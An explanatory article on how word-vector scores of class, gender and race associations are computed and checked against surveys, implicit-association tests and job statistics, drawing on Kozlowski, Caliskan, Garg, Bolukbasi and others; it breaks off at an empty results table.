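# Checking word-embedding measures of culture and stereotypes against surveys

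## How word vectors are turned into scores of cultural association

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns the list from the words that appear around that word in a large body of text, called the corpus. Words with similar surroundings get similar lists, so the similarity between two lists is a rough measure of how close the words are in meaning. Engineers built word vectors for search, translation and other language software.

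Since the mid-2010s, social scientists have also read the vectors as a record of culture. They choose two opposites, such as "rich" and "poor", and compute where a third word lies between them. If "golf" lies towards the rich end and "boxing" towards the poor end, they infer that the people who wrote the corpus associate golf with wealth and boxing with poverty. The same calculation can place "nurse" between "she" and "he", or "thug" between "good" and "bad". The method appeals to researchers because they can score almost any word in a corpus, even one of books from the 1910s, whereas a survey covers a few dozen or a few hundred words and can question only living people.

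The most direct way to check whether such a score matches what people believe is to ask them. In *The Geometry of Culture* (2019), Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans had 398 people in the United States rate 59 words, including "steak" and "opera", for class, gender and race, and compared the average ratings with scores from word vectors. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (2020), Joseph and Morgan made a similar comparison on seventeen dimensions for identity words, which are words for kinds of people, such as "doctor", "mother" or "thug". In both studies, the word-vector score takes several steps to produce, and each step involves a choice.

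### Learning vectors from neighbouring words

Most of this research uses vectors from one of two programs, word2vec or GloVe. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the two learning methods behind word2vec. Both methods turn a corpus into a long series of prediction tasks.

The first method, continuous bag-of-words, predicts a missing word from the words on either side of it. Arseniev-Koehler (2021) describes the procedure in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*. Every word starts with a vector of random numbers. The program takes a short stretch of text with one word removed, averages the vectors of the remaining words, and predicts the word whose vector is most similar to that average. It then compares the prediction with the removed word and adjusts the vectors slightly to reduce the error on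 that text. After many rounds, words used in similar contexts have similar vectors, and the researcher stops the training and keeps the vectors. Mikolov and colleagues got their best results with four words on each side of the missing word.

The second method, skip-gram, instead predicts the neighbours from the word. In their experiments, Mikolov and colleagues set the maximum distance to ten words on each side. For each word, the program picks a random distance from one to ten and trains only on the neighbours within it, so it uses close neighbours more often than distant ones.

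Skip-gram also shows most clearly why two words can end up close together without ever appearing together. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) explains that each word has two vectors: an input vector, which becomes the word embedding, and an output vector, which represents the word as a neighbour of other words. Training raises the inner product (the two lists multiplied position by position, then summed) between a word's input vector and the output vectors of its neighbours. In an example from Kozlowski and colleagues, if "doctor" and "lawyer" both often appear near "office" and "work", their input vectors move towards the output vectors of those two words. The two professions therefore become close even if no sentence in the corpus contains both.

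GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published in 2014, first builds a table of how often words appear near each other. The table has a row and a column for every word, so it may have hundreds of thousands of columns. GloVe then compresses each row into a vector of a few hundred numbers. Words with similar patterns of counts get similar vectors, so the vectors for "doctor" and "lawyer" can be similar even if the two words never appear near each other.

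Each word gets one vector, usually a list of a few hundred numbers. The most widely used set, which Google trained with word2vec on news articles, has 300 numbers for each of three million words and phrases. A single number generally has no meaning that a person could name, and only the relations between whole vectors carry information.

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) explains why simply counting how often "nurse" appears next to "female" and next to "male" would be a misleading measure of gender association. Writers mention what is unusual and leave the expected unsaid, so "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback". A direct count would therefore rate nurses as more masculine than quarterbacks. Word vectors also draw on the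 other words that appear around "nurse", and in the Google News vectors "nurse" lies closer to "female" than to "male".

### From nearness to a direction

The standard measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors $w$ and $y$,

$$\cos(w,y)=\frac{w\cdot y}{\|w\|\,\|y\|}$$

where $w\cdot y$ is the inner product and $\|w\|$ is the length of $w$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Researchers usually begin by rescaling every vector to length 1. The denominator is then 1 as well, and the cosine is just the inner product.

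Cosine similarity with "rich" alone is a poor measure of a word's association with wealth, because opposites appear in similar contexts. Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024) point out in *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis* that writers use many of the same words, such as "money", to discuss poverty and affluence. The vectors for "rich" and "poor" are therefore fairly close together, and a word near one of them is likely to be near the other.

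Subtracting the vector for "poor" from the vector for "rich" cancels much of what the two words share and keeps what separates them. The idea grew out of word2vec, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" behaves like a step along a gender scale. Kozlowski and colleagues found that the same arithmetic works for class. In the Google News vectors, "hockey" plus "affluence" minus "poverty" lands near "lacrosse".

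A direction of this kind is a semantic dimension, and the words that mark its two ends are the seed words. To get an association score, a researcher

1. chooses a corpus and trains vectors on it, or downloads vectors that somebody else has trained;
2. chooses seed words for the two ends of the dimension;
3. combines the seed words' vectors into a direction;
4. computes where the word of interest lies along that direction.

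Joseph and Morgan describe the same procedure in three stages, merging the third and fourth steps. The choice of corpus and seed words is a large, separate subject. The literature has several formulas for carrying out steps three and four.

### The formulas

Kozlowski and colleagues use pairs of antonyms. For affluence the pairs include rich–poor, affluence–poverty and priceless–worthless. With $P$ for the set of pairs and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two vectors in a pair, the direction is the mean of the differences, and the score is the cosine of the word with that direction:

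$$d=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}(p_1-p_2),\qquad \text{score}(w)=\cos(w,d)$$

A word with a positive score lies towards the rich end. Calculating the score is often called "projecting" the word onto the dimension, and for vectors of length 1 the projection equals the cosine. Averaging over many pairs matters because single words have quirks, such as "man" also being a verb and an exclamation. Some researchers average all the words at each end first and then subtract one average from the other. Stoltz and colleagues call this the pooled method, and it works even when the two lists differ in length. If the lists are equal in length and nothing is rescaled, the pooled and paired methods give the same direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead take the differences within ten gender pairs, such as she–he and mother–father, and use their first principal component, the single direction that accounts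 for most of the variation among them.

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, dispenses with an explicit direction. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published it in 2017 as a counterpart to the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer people's associations from how quickly they sort words. In the form that *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) gives, the score of one word $w$ is its mean cosine similarity with a first set of attribute words $A$, minus its mean cosine similarity with a second set $B$:

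$$s(w,A,B)=\underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(a,w)-\underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(b,w)$$

The full test compares two groups of words, such as male names $X$ and female names $Y$, by their association with career words $A$ and family words $B$. The test statistic is the average of $s$ over $X$ minus the average of $s$ over $Y$. A positive value means that male names are more strongly associated with career words, relative to family words, than female names are. To judge whether chance could produce the result, the analyst repeatedly reshuffles all the names into two random groups and counts how often the statistic is at least as large as the original.

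Published WEAT results often give an effect size instead, which is the statistic divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over all the words in both groups. Halving every difference of cosines would leave the effect size unchanged, so a large effect size shows that the two groups are well separated relative to the spread of the words, but not how far apart they are in cosine terms. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that a measured effect size may also be an artefact of how the vectors are distributed in the space, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The word-level score $s(w,A,B)$ is the useful part of WEAT for comparison with a survey, since a survey also yields one number per word.

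Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, work with straight-line distances. They average the words for each group into a group vector, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and subtract one distance from the other. For a single word $w$ the score is

$$\|w-v_1\|-\|w-v_2\|$$

and for a list of words, such as all occupations, they add up the scores. A positive value means that the word lies closer to the second group.

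On a single dimension, the choice between the first two formulas hardly matters. With the same seed words, the projection and the word-level WEAT score put all words in the same order and differ only in scale. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is an inner product, so the difference of mean cosines equals $w\cdot(\bar a-\bar b)$, where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages of the two seed lists. This equals the projection score, which is the cosine of $w$ with the direction $\bar a-\bar b$, multiplied by $\|\bar a-\bar b\|$, which is the same for every word.

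The distance formula is not an exact multiple of the others, but in practice it comes close. Garg and colleagues recomputed their scores with cosines for eight combinations of vectors, word lists and groups, and the new scores correlated with the originals at between .973 and .999. The distance formula can still move the zero point, because it depends on the length of each group's vector. That vector is the average of the vectors in the group's word list, and it is short when they point in many directions. If a word has the same inner product with both group vectors, the distance formula counts the group with the shorter vector as nearer.

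Scores also depend on whether the formula rescales word vectors. Among the formulas Joseph and Morgan list, the one from Ethayarajh and colleagues keeps the vectors at their original length, so if two words are at the same angle to the direction, the word with the longer vector gets the more extreme score. Joseph and Morgan found that the choice of formula makes little difference to how well scores agree with surveys.

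### A worked example

Real word vectors have hundreds of positions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented example, "rich" is (0.6, 0.8), "poor" is (−0.6, 0.8), and the table below gives the vectors for three sports. All five vectors have length 1.

The two seed words share their second entry, 0.8, which could stand for everything that talk of wealth and talk of poverty have in common. Their cosine similarity is −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28, so the words are mildly similar even though they are opposites. Subtracting "poor" from "rich" cancels the shared entry and gives (1.2, 0), which points along the first axis. The projection of each sport onto this axis is its first entry.

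| Word | Vector | Cosine with "rich" | Cosine with "poor" | Projection | Difference of cosines | Difference of distances | Invented survey mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| golf | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.13 | 80 |
| baseball | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| boxing | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.6 | 0.936 | −0.28 | −0.336 | −0.54 | 30 |

Comparing a word with only one pole can be misleading. "Boxing" has a cosine of 0.936 with "poor" and 0.6 with "rich", which places it on the poor side. The 0.6 on its own would suggest a fairly wealthy sport.

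The differences of cosines are 0.96, 0 and −0.336. Each is the projection multiplied by 1.2, the length of the vector (1.2, 0), as the algebra implies. The differences of distances are calculated as the distance to "poor" minus the distance to "rich", so that positive again means rich. They keep the words in the same order but are not a constant multiple of the projections. Golf's score is about 1.4 times its projection, and boxing's is about 1.9 times. The distance scores still correlate with the projections at 0.998.

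The example follows a real pattern. When Kozlowski and colleagues projected sports onto their affluence dimension, golf, tennis and volleyball fell on the rich side and boxing and camping on the poor side, while baseball and basketball were nearly at right angles to it.

### Comparing the scores with a survey

The last column of the table holds survey means, the average ratings that respondents might give each sport on a scale from 0 (very working class) to 100 (very upper class). To compare them with the scores, nearly everyone in this literature uses the Pearson correlation. For scores $x_i$ and survey means $y_i$ with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$,

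$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The result runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and near 0 when no straight line describes them. Some authors report $r^2$, the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. This makes the same agreement look weaker, since an $r$ of .7 is an $r^2$ of .49. Others report Spearman's correlation, which applies Pearson's formula to ranks and so depends only on how closely the two measures agree on the order of the words.

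For the three sports, $r$ is about 0.99, but this is weak evidence because three points easily fall near a line. If scores and ratings were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up about one time in ten. A real check needs dozens or hundreds of words.

Psychologists call this kind of agreement between independent measures of the same thing convergent validity. Joseph and Morgan define the accuracy of an embedding-based measure as its Pearson correlation with the mean survey response. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead compared two sets of vectors, one from word2vec and Google News, the other from GloVe and a crawl of the web. They scored occupations on a scale from "she" to "he" in each set and got a Spearman correlation of 0.81. That is good evidence that the scores are stable, but weaker evidence that they match anyone's beliefs, because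 the two sets may not be independent and could share the same distortion.

Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not simply track something else. Suppose an analyst's seed words for wealth include "exquisite" and "classy", which are also compliments. The affluence score might then partly measure how pleasant a thing sounds, and it could still correlate with survey ratings of class if respondents think of upper-class things as pleasant. To check for this, the analyst could also collect ratings of pleasantness and test whether the affluence score correlates more strongly with the class ratings. Similarly, Kozlowski and colleagues expected their black–white dimension to pick up associations with colour unrelated to race.

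Arseniev-Koehler separates two readings of the distributional hypothesis, the principle behind word vectors. The strong reading holds that a word's meaning is its pattern of use, while the weak reading holds only that meaning correlates with use. A researcher who holds the strong reading and claims only to describe a corpus does not need a survey, because the vectors already record how people use words. For a claim about what Americans think of boxing, the weak reading applies, and the researcher has to show that the correlation exists.

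### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation does not depend on where zero lies or what the units are. Adding 15 to every survey mean in the example would give golf 95, baseball 65 and boxing 45, and the correlation would still be exactly the same, at 0.99. But baseball, which has a score of exactly 0, would now be well on the upper-class side of the survey scale. Multiplying all the scores by ten would also leave $r$ unchanged. A high $r$ therefore supports statements such as "golf has more upper-class associations than boxing", but it does not show that a score of 0 means "neutral" or that a score of 0.2 is large.

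A word scores zero on the rich–poor dimension when it is equally similar to both poles. Baseball scores zero because its cosine with each pole is 0.8. In a space with a third axis, a word with the vector (0, 0, 1) would also score zero, because its cosine with each pole is 0. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a word closely associated with talk of money from one unrelated to it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that, in the Google News vectors, "male" and "female" both fall on the female side of zero on their gender direction, with "female" further out. They speculated that phrases such as "male nurse" might be the cause. The two words are still in the right order, which would raise a correlation with survey ratings even though "male" has the wrong sign.

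Whether a score of zero means neutral has to be tested separately, and Garg and colleagues did this for gender. They compared the gender scores of occupations with the share $p$ of women in each occupation in 2015, expressed as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equals 0 when the split is even. The fitted line passed through the origin, so occupations with about as many women as men had scores near zero. They found nearly the same when they compared the scores of adjectives with people's ratings of how typical each one is of men or women. A fitted line can also be used to convert scores into percentages. In their vectors from twentieth-century American text, a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce that was about 12 per cent women. These results hold for gender, with their seed words and their formula, and do not show that zero is neutral on a dimension of class or race.

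### Why validity matters

Researchers use these scores in two ways, both of which Joseph and Morgan had in mind. The first is to describe a society's prejudices, including those of periods and groups that no survey reached. An invalid score leads researchers to false conclusions about history, such as that a stereotype faded when only the vocabulary changed.

The other use is to audit language software for bias, because programs that rank or label people may use word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which someone searches a university directory for a doctoral student in computer science and two pages are identical except for the names Mary and John. If the vectors place computing terms closer to male names, the search would rank John's page above Mary's. To measure the overall bias in a set of vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues average the absolute cosine between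 gender-neutral words and the gender direction. The average is 0.08 for 327 occupations in the Google News vectors. This measure treats every departure from zero as bias, so an auditor who relies on it needs the zero point to be correct, unlike a historian who only wants to rank sports from poor to rich. Correlating the scores with a survey will not reveal a misplaced zero.

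## Choosing the human judgments to check a score against

A researcher checking a score against people's judgments first has to decide which judgments to use. If "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he", the score could reflect people's own attitudes to men and women in nursing, their knowledge of a stereotype they may reject, their beliefs about how many nurses are women, or the actual number of women in nursing.

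A survey respondent might think that men and women make equally good nurses, but know that most people picture a nurse as a woman. She might also guess that 70 per cent of nurses are women in a country where the true figure is 90 per cent.

| Target | Question that would elicit it | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Personal attitude | Do you think nursing suits women better, men better, or both equally? | Both equally |
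| Knowledge of a stereotype | Do most people in this country see nursing as a job for women or for men? | For women |
| Belief about facts | What percentage of nurses are women? | 70 |
| The facts | None; a statistics office counts nurses | (90) |

A score on the female side of zero would disagree with her attitude but agree with everything else in the table. Word vectors do not separate the four targets. A report on hospital staffing, a joke about male nurses and an essay attacking the joke all use "nurse" near words for men and women, and the training program processes all three in the same way.

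### How the wording changes the answer

Psychologists who want to measure people's beliefs about facts say so in their instructions. *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?* (Gygax, Garnham and Doehren, 2016) describes a questionnaire on 422 English names for occupations and social roles. It asked respondents for "what you think is the real proportion of men and women" in each group, and told them not to give their views on gender equality.

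Susan Fiske and colleagues developed a widely used survey of how warm and how competent people consider various social groups. They wanted to measure people's knowledge of stereotypes, so they told respondents "We are not interested in your personal beliefs" and asked how others view each group. They hoped that people would answer more frankly if they did not have to present the opinions as their own. Many later studies used the same rating scales but asked for respondents' own views.

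Findor, Lášticová and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map*, tested whether people answer differently when asked for most people's view of a group instead of their own. They randomly assigned 1,269 ethnic Slovaks to rate either the Roma or the Hungarian minority, and to give either their own view or that of most people in Slovakia. Respondents rated the Roma as less warm and competent when they answered for most people than when they answered for themselves. For the Hungarians, the two instructions gave similar ratings of warmth and competence. The gaps between the two instructions were much larger on questions about emotions and behaviour, such as whether one would help or exclude members of the group. Their exact size is uncertain, because a statistical check suggested that the scales did not work identically under the two instructions.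 Findor and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat personal and shared stereotypes as potentially separate.

The same people can give different answers when asked about a stereotype and about their own beliefs. In *Revisiting the role of attention in the “weapon focus effect”*, 67 participants judged whether a Black or a White man was more likely to commit a crime with a weapon, on a scale from 0 (the White man) to 10 (the Black man), with 5 meaning no difference. Their answers averaged 7.42 when they were asked what existing stereotypes imply and 4.79 when they were asked what they personally believed. A word-vector score that linked Black men with weapons would agree with the stereotype average but not with the personal-belief average.

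Beliefs about facts and the facts themselves are often much closer together. Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015), in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, compared the questionnaire's results with the actual share of women in each role in the United Kingdom, mostly from government statistics. For the 205 roles with good data, the correlation was 0.849. Yet the beliefs were much less extreme than the facts. The line that best predicted them was

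$$\text{judged share}=0.242+0.479\times\text{true share}$$

so for an occupation in which 90 per cent of workers are women, the predicted judgment is only about 67 per cent. Some of this may come from respondents' reluctance to pick the ends of a scale.

Official figures also have errors. The British statistics gave no number for women shoemakers because there were too few for a reliable estimate. Garnham and colleagues had to enter a share of zero, although the true share could have been as high as 43 per cent. "Manager" appeared in 1,336 job descriptions, and nobody knows which of them respondents had in mind. For the 85 roles with problems like these, the correlation between beliefs and official figures fell to 0.273. A word-vector score could therefore correlate poorly with official figures simply because the occupational categories do not match the words.

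The right human judgments to check a score against depend on the claim. A historian who writes that Americans despised boxers needs evidence about attitudes, but one who writes that Americans knew boxing as a poor man's sport needs evidence about a shared stereotype. The survey questions in this literature are rarely that specific. Kozlowski and colleagues asked "how would you rate a steak?" on a scale from working class to upper class. Respondents could answer with their own impression, what they thought was the general view, or a guess about who eats steak. Joseph and Morgan asked what percentage of people with a given identity are Black, which is a factual question. For goodness, they used a scale from "bad, awful" to "good, nice", which is closer to measuring an attitude. A difference in accuracy between their race and goodness scores could therefore come partly from the questions.

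### The semantic differential

The scale from bad to good is an example of the semantic differential, a method that Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum set out in 1957. Respondents place many words between many pairs of opposites, for example "dictator" between "smooth" and "rough". The format closely matches a semantic dimension, since both give a word one position between two poles.

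Osgood and colleagues found that ratings on different scales rise and fall together. A word that people rate as good, for instance, will usually also get a high rating for kindness and beauty. They used factor analysis, a statistical technique that replaces many correlated scales with a few underlying ones, and three factors accounted for much of the variation:

- evaluation, or how good or bad something is;
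- potency, or how powerful or weak it is;
- activity, or how lively or sluggish it is.

A hero and a tyrant differ greatly on evaluation, but both may rank high on potency. The same factors appeared when people rated paintings, sculptures and even sonar signals.

The three factors do not cover all of a word's meaning. When Osgood and colleagues chose scales that had little to do with one another, the factors explained a fairly small part of the variation. Osgood concluded in 1969 that the method captures the emotional side of meaning and misses much of what words denote. "Nurse" and "teacher" could have nearly identical ratings on all three factors even though they name different jobs.

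The factors can also merge. In ratings of political concepts, respondents tended to rate the concepts they considered good as strong and active too. A potency score that actually measures evaluation could therefore correlate fairly well with potency ratings of political words, even though it lacks discriminant validity.

### Why researchers average, and what averages hide

Nearly all comparisons use the survey mean for each word. One reason is that a single person's ratings are noisy, and the noise shrinks as more people rate the word. If $\rho$ is the typical correlation between two respondents' ratings across a set of words, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of $k$ respondents, which is the share of its variation that does not come from such noise:

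$$\text{reliability}=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho=0.3$, the mean of four respondents' answers has a reliability of 0.63 and the mean of fifteen has 0.87, so fifteen people who agree only loosely can produce a fairly stable average.

The other reason is theoretical. A corpus pools the writing of many people, and researchers want to compare it with something equally collective. Joseph and Morgan rely on psychological anthropology's idea of culture as consensus. William Batchelder and A. Kimball Romney treated respondents like students taking a test for which the researcher has no answer key. If the culture has a single set of correct answers, the people who know them best will agree with one another, and the researcher can reconstruct the key from their answers. On this view, disagreement is mostly error, and averaging removes it.

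Joseph and Morgan cite evidence that people agree on most of their beliefs about kinds of people, but they acknowledge many counterexamples. Political words are an obvious place to look for them. If half of a sample rates "conservative" at 90 out of 100 for goodness and the other half rates it at 10, the mean is 50, the same as for a word that everybody finds neutral. A word-vector score near the middle would match this mean but describe no one in the sample. The standard deviation of the ratings is easy to report and would reveal the split.

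When groups disagree, the mean also depends on who answers. If one group rates a word at 80 and another at 20, a sample with 70 per cent from the first group has a mean of 62. A corpus in which that group wrote 90 per cent of the text would, at best, reflect a mean of 74. Kozlowski and colleagues weighted their respondents by race, education and sex to bring the sample closer to the US population. But they acknowledge that a relatively elite group wrote the books in one of their corpora, and weighting the survey does not change that.

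### Reaction times and job statistics

The best-known early evidence that word vectors match human associations came from a reaction-time test rather than a survey. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan compared vectors with published results from the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In an IAT, people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, while insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, the pairings are swapped. Most people are faster when flowers go with pleasant words, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a measure of association. The effect size $d$ is the difference between the average response times (on a logarithmic scale) divided by their standard deviation, and by convention 0.8 is large.

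Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text and applied their test, the WEAT, to the word lists from the original experiments. They dropped some names that were too rare in the corpus.

| Association | People in the IAT | IAT effect size | WEAT effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
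| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths with male words, arts with female words | 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science with male words, arts with female words | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental disease temporary, physical disease permanent | 135 | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 43,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 |

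All eight associations run in the same direction in people and in vectors. If each direction were a coin toss, this would happen once in 256 times. But the effect sizes do not correspond. The correlation between those for people and those for vectors is about −0.14, and the association between gender and career has the smallest effect in people but the largest in the vectors. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly, since an IAT measures variation among people and a WEAT measures variation among words. All eight tests also cover associations that people do have, so we can't tell from them whether the vectors would correctly give a result near zero for an association that people lack.

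Caliskan and colleagues also took names from a field experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés. Identical résumés were 50 per cent more likely to lead to an interview offer with European American names than with African American ones. In the vectors, the European American names were closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. This fits the idea that employers act on associations in ordinary language, but it does not show that the associations caused their decisions.

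For the comparison with facts, Caliskan and colleagues scored each word by

$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\text{std-dev}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

where $A$ holds female words and $B$ male words. The numerator is the word-level WEAT score. The denominator differs from word to word, so this formula can put words in a different order from a projection. Across 50 occupations, the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of workers who were women in 2015. For first names that both men and women bear, the correlation with the percentage of women among their bearers was 0.84. Caliskan and colleagues suggest that it may be lower because their name data came from the 1990 census.

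Neither comparison measures what people believe. Participants in an IAT don't state opinions, and psychologists dispute how far the response times reflect a person's own attitudes and how far they reflect familiarity with a stereotype. The test also produces one number for a whole contrast, such as male names against female names, so it can't show whether "nurse" is more feminine than "teacher".

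The occupational figures give a number for each word, but they describe employment. The Census Bureau collects them for the Bureau of Labor Statistics in a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, which asks people about their work, not how they picture a typical nurse. Word vectors could match the figures because writers share a stereotype, or because newspapers mostly write about nurses who are women, and so use "she".

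A score that matches the facts may not match beliefs, even when beliefs track the facts closely. Suppose that beliefs about these 50 occupations correlate with the facts at 0.849, as in the British data. If a score correlates with the facts at 0.90, its correlation with beliefs could lie anywhere between about 0.53 and 0.99, and only a survey can narrow that range.

### Does survey error make the agreement look worse?

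Even a survey that asks the right question measures the answer with some error. Random error lowers correlations, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed by how much:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_x\,\text{rel}_y}$$

Here $\text{rel}_x$ and $\text{rel}_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Kozlowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between class ratings and scores from the Google News vectors. If the survey means had a reliability of 0.9 and the scores had one of 0.8, then

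$$r_{\text{true}}=\frac{0.58}{\sqrt{0.9\times0.8}}\approx\frac{0.58}{0.849}\approx0.68$$

With these reliabilities, the observed correlation would be expected to reach only about 0.85 even if the true agreement were perfect.

The two reliabilities in this example are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. If the survey's reliability were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the corrected correlation would be 0.92. A researcher can estimate the survey's reliability by splitting the respondents into random halves, correlating the two sets of means, and using the Spearman–Brown formula to adjust for the smaller samples. For the scores, the researcher can train vectors on separate parts of the corpus, as Kozlowski and colleagues did with 20 parts to put error margins around their estimates.

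They also argue that bias and measurement error in their online survey "should only attenuate" its agreement with the vectors, which would make the reported correlations conservative. Random error does lower a correlation on average, although with only 59 words chance can also raise it. The effect of bias depends on the kind. If respondents shrink all their answers towards the middle by the same proportion, as the British respondents roughly did with the share of women, the correlation stays the same, because it ignores shifts and changes of scale. A distortion that affects only the survey and is unrelated to the scores will lower the correlation.

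A bias that the text and the respondents share can raise it. Suppose again that pleasantness colours both the class scores and the class ratings. Let the class component of each measure have a variance of 1, let the two class components correlate at 0.4, and add to both measures the same pleasantness component, unrelated to class, with a variance of 0.5. The observed correlation is then

$$\frac{0.4+0.5}{1+0.5}=0.6$$

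The reported agreement overstates the true agreement by half. Correcting for attenuation would increase the overstatement, because a shared bias is perfectly repeatable and so counts as reliable variation. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the corrected figure would be 0.71.

Text and surveys could plausibly share biases. Online survey workers may resemble the people who write web pages more than they resemble the general public, in which case their ratings would agree with web text better than the public's would. Writers and respondents may also both hold back hostile opinions about a group. The text and the survey would then agree, but neither would accurately reflect private attitudes.

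If the researcher can name the suspected bias, a further set of ratings can help correct for it. In the example, pleasantness correlates at 0.577 with both measures. The partial correlation, which removes what each measure shares with pleasantness, is $(0.6-0.577^2)/(1-0.577^2)=0.4$. This matches the true value because the example assumes perfect pleasantness ratings and no real link between pleasantness and class. If people do consider upper-class things more pleasant, the calculation will also remove part of the association the researcher wants to measure.

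## Checking everyday objects against ratings of class, gender and race

Kozlowski and colleagues wanted to use word vectors to study how Americans of the past thought about social class. They could not survey readers from 1910, so they first tested the method against a survey of living people. The survey ratings agreed strongly with the vectors on gender and moderately on class. On race, agreement ranged from weak to strong across the three sets of vectors they used.

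### The respondents and the words

The respondents were 398 users in the United States of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They took the survey in two waves, in October 2016 and December 2017, for $1.75 each. They rated 59 words on three scales from 0 to 100. The class scale ran from very working class to very upper class, the gender scale from very feminine to very masculine, and the race scale from very white to very African American. The survey was advertised as taking fifteen minutes, which allows about five seconds for each of the 177 ratings, so the answers are probably first impressions.

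| Topic | Words |
|---|---|
| Occupations | banker, carpenter, doctor, engineer, hairdresser, journalist, lawyer, nanny, nurse, plumber, scientist |
| Clothing | blouse, briefcase, dress, necklace, pants, shirt, shorts, socks, suit, tuxedo |
| Sports | baseball, basketball, boxing, golf, hockey, soccer, softball, tennis, volleyball |
| First names | Aaliyah, Amy, Connor, Jake, Jamal, Molly, Shanice, Tyrone |
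| Music | bluegrass, hip hop, jazz, opera, punk, rap, techno |
| Vehicles | bicycle, limousine, minivan, motorcycle, skateboard, SUV, truck |
| Food | beer, cheesecake, hamburger, pastry, salad, steak, wine |

Kozlowski and colleagues picked words they expected to differ widely on the scales. They took first names from lists of the names that best predict whether a child born in California between 1961 and 2000 was Black or white. For the other topics, they chose things that earlier research had described as markers of class, race or gender.

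The sample differed from the country as a whole. About 51 per cent of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, against 31 per cent of the population, and their average age was 34, compared with 47 for the population. The weights correct for some of this. African Americans, for example, made up 6.5 per cent of the sample but 12.5 per cent of the population, so weighting by race alone would count each of them as 1.9 people. But the weights ignore age, and they can't make up for having only 26 African American respondents.

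The weights changed the survey means only slightly, by at most 2.5 points. The study's public data and code, *Geometry of Culture*, include the means with and without weights.

The means are also precise. Their standard errors, which measure how much a mean would vary between samples of respondents, are all below 2 points, while the class means have a standard deviation of about 19 points across the 59 words. Random differences between respondents make up less than half of one per cent of the variation in the means, so the survey's reliability is above 0.99. A correlation of 0.58 would still round to 0.58 after correcting for this noise. If class scores agree only moderately with the survey, the reason could be a biased sample or a vague question, but not too few respondents.

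### The correlations

The three sets of vectors differ in both text and training method:

- Google Ngrams: word2vec (skip-gram) vectors that Kozlowski and colleagues trained on American books from 2000 to 2012. Google releases this text only as short strings with counts, and they used strings of five words that occur more than 40 times in the whole collection.
- Google News: ready-made word2vec (continuous bag-of-words) vectors from 100 billion words of news.
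- Common Crawl: ready-made GloVe vectors from millions of web pages.

They built the class dimension from 42 pairs of seed words for wealth and poverty, the gender dimension from ten pairs and the race dimension from seven. Their code rescales each pair's difference vector to length 1 before averaging, so each pair has equal influence on the dimension.

The table gives the correlations between scores and survey means. In brackets are 95 per cent intervals, calculated here from the number of words.

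| Vectors | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
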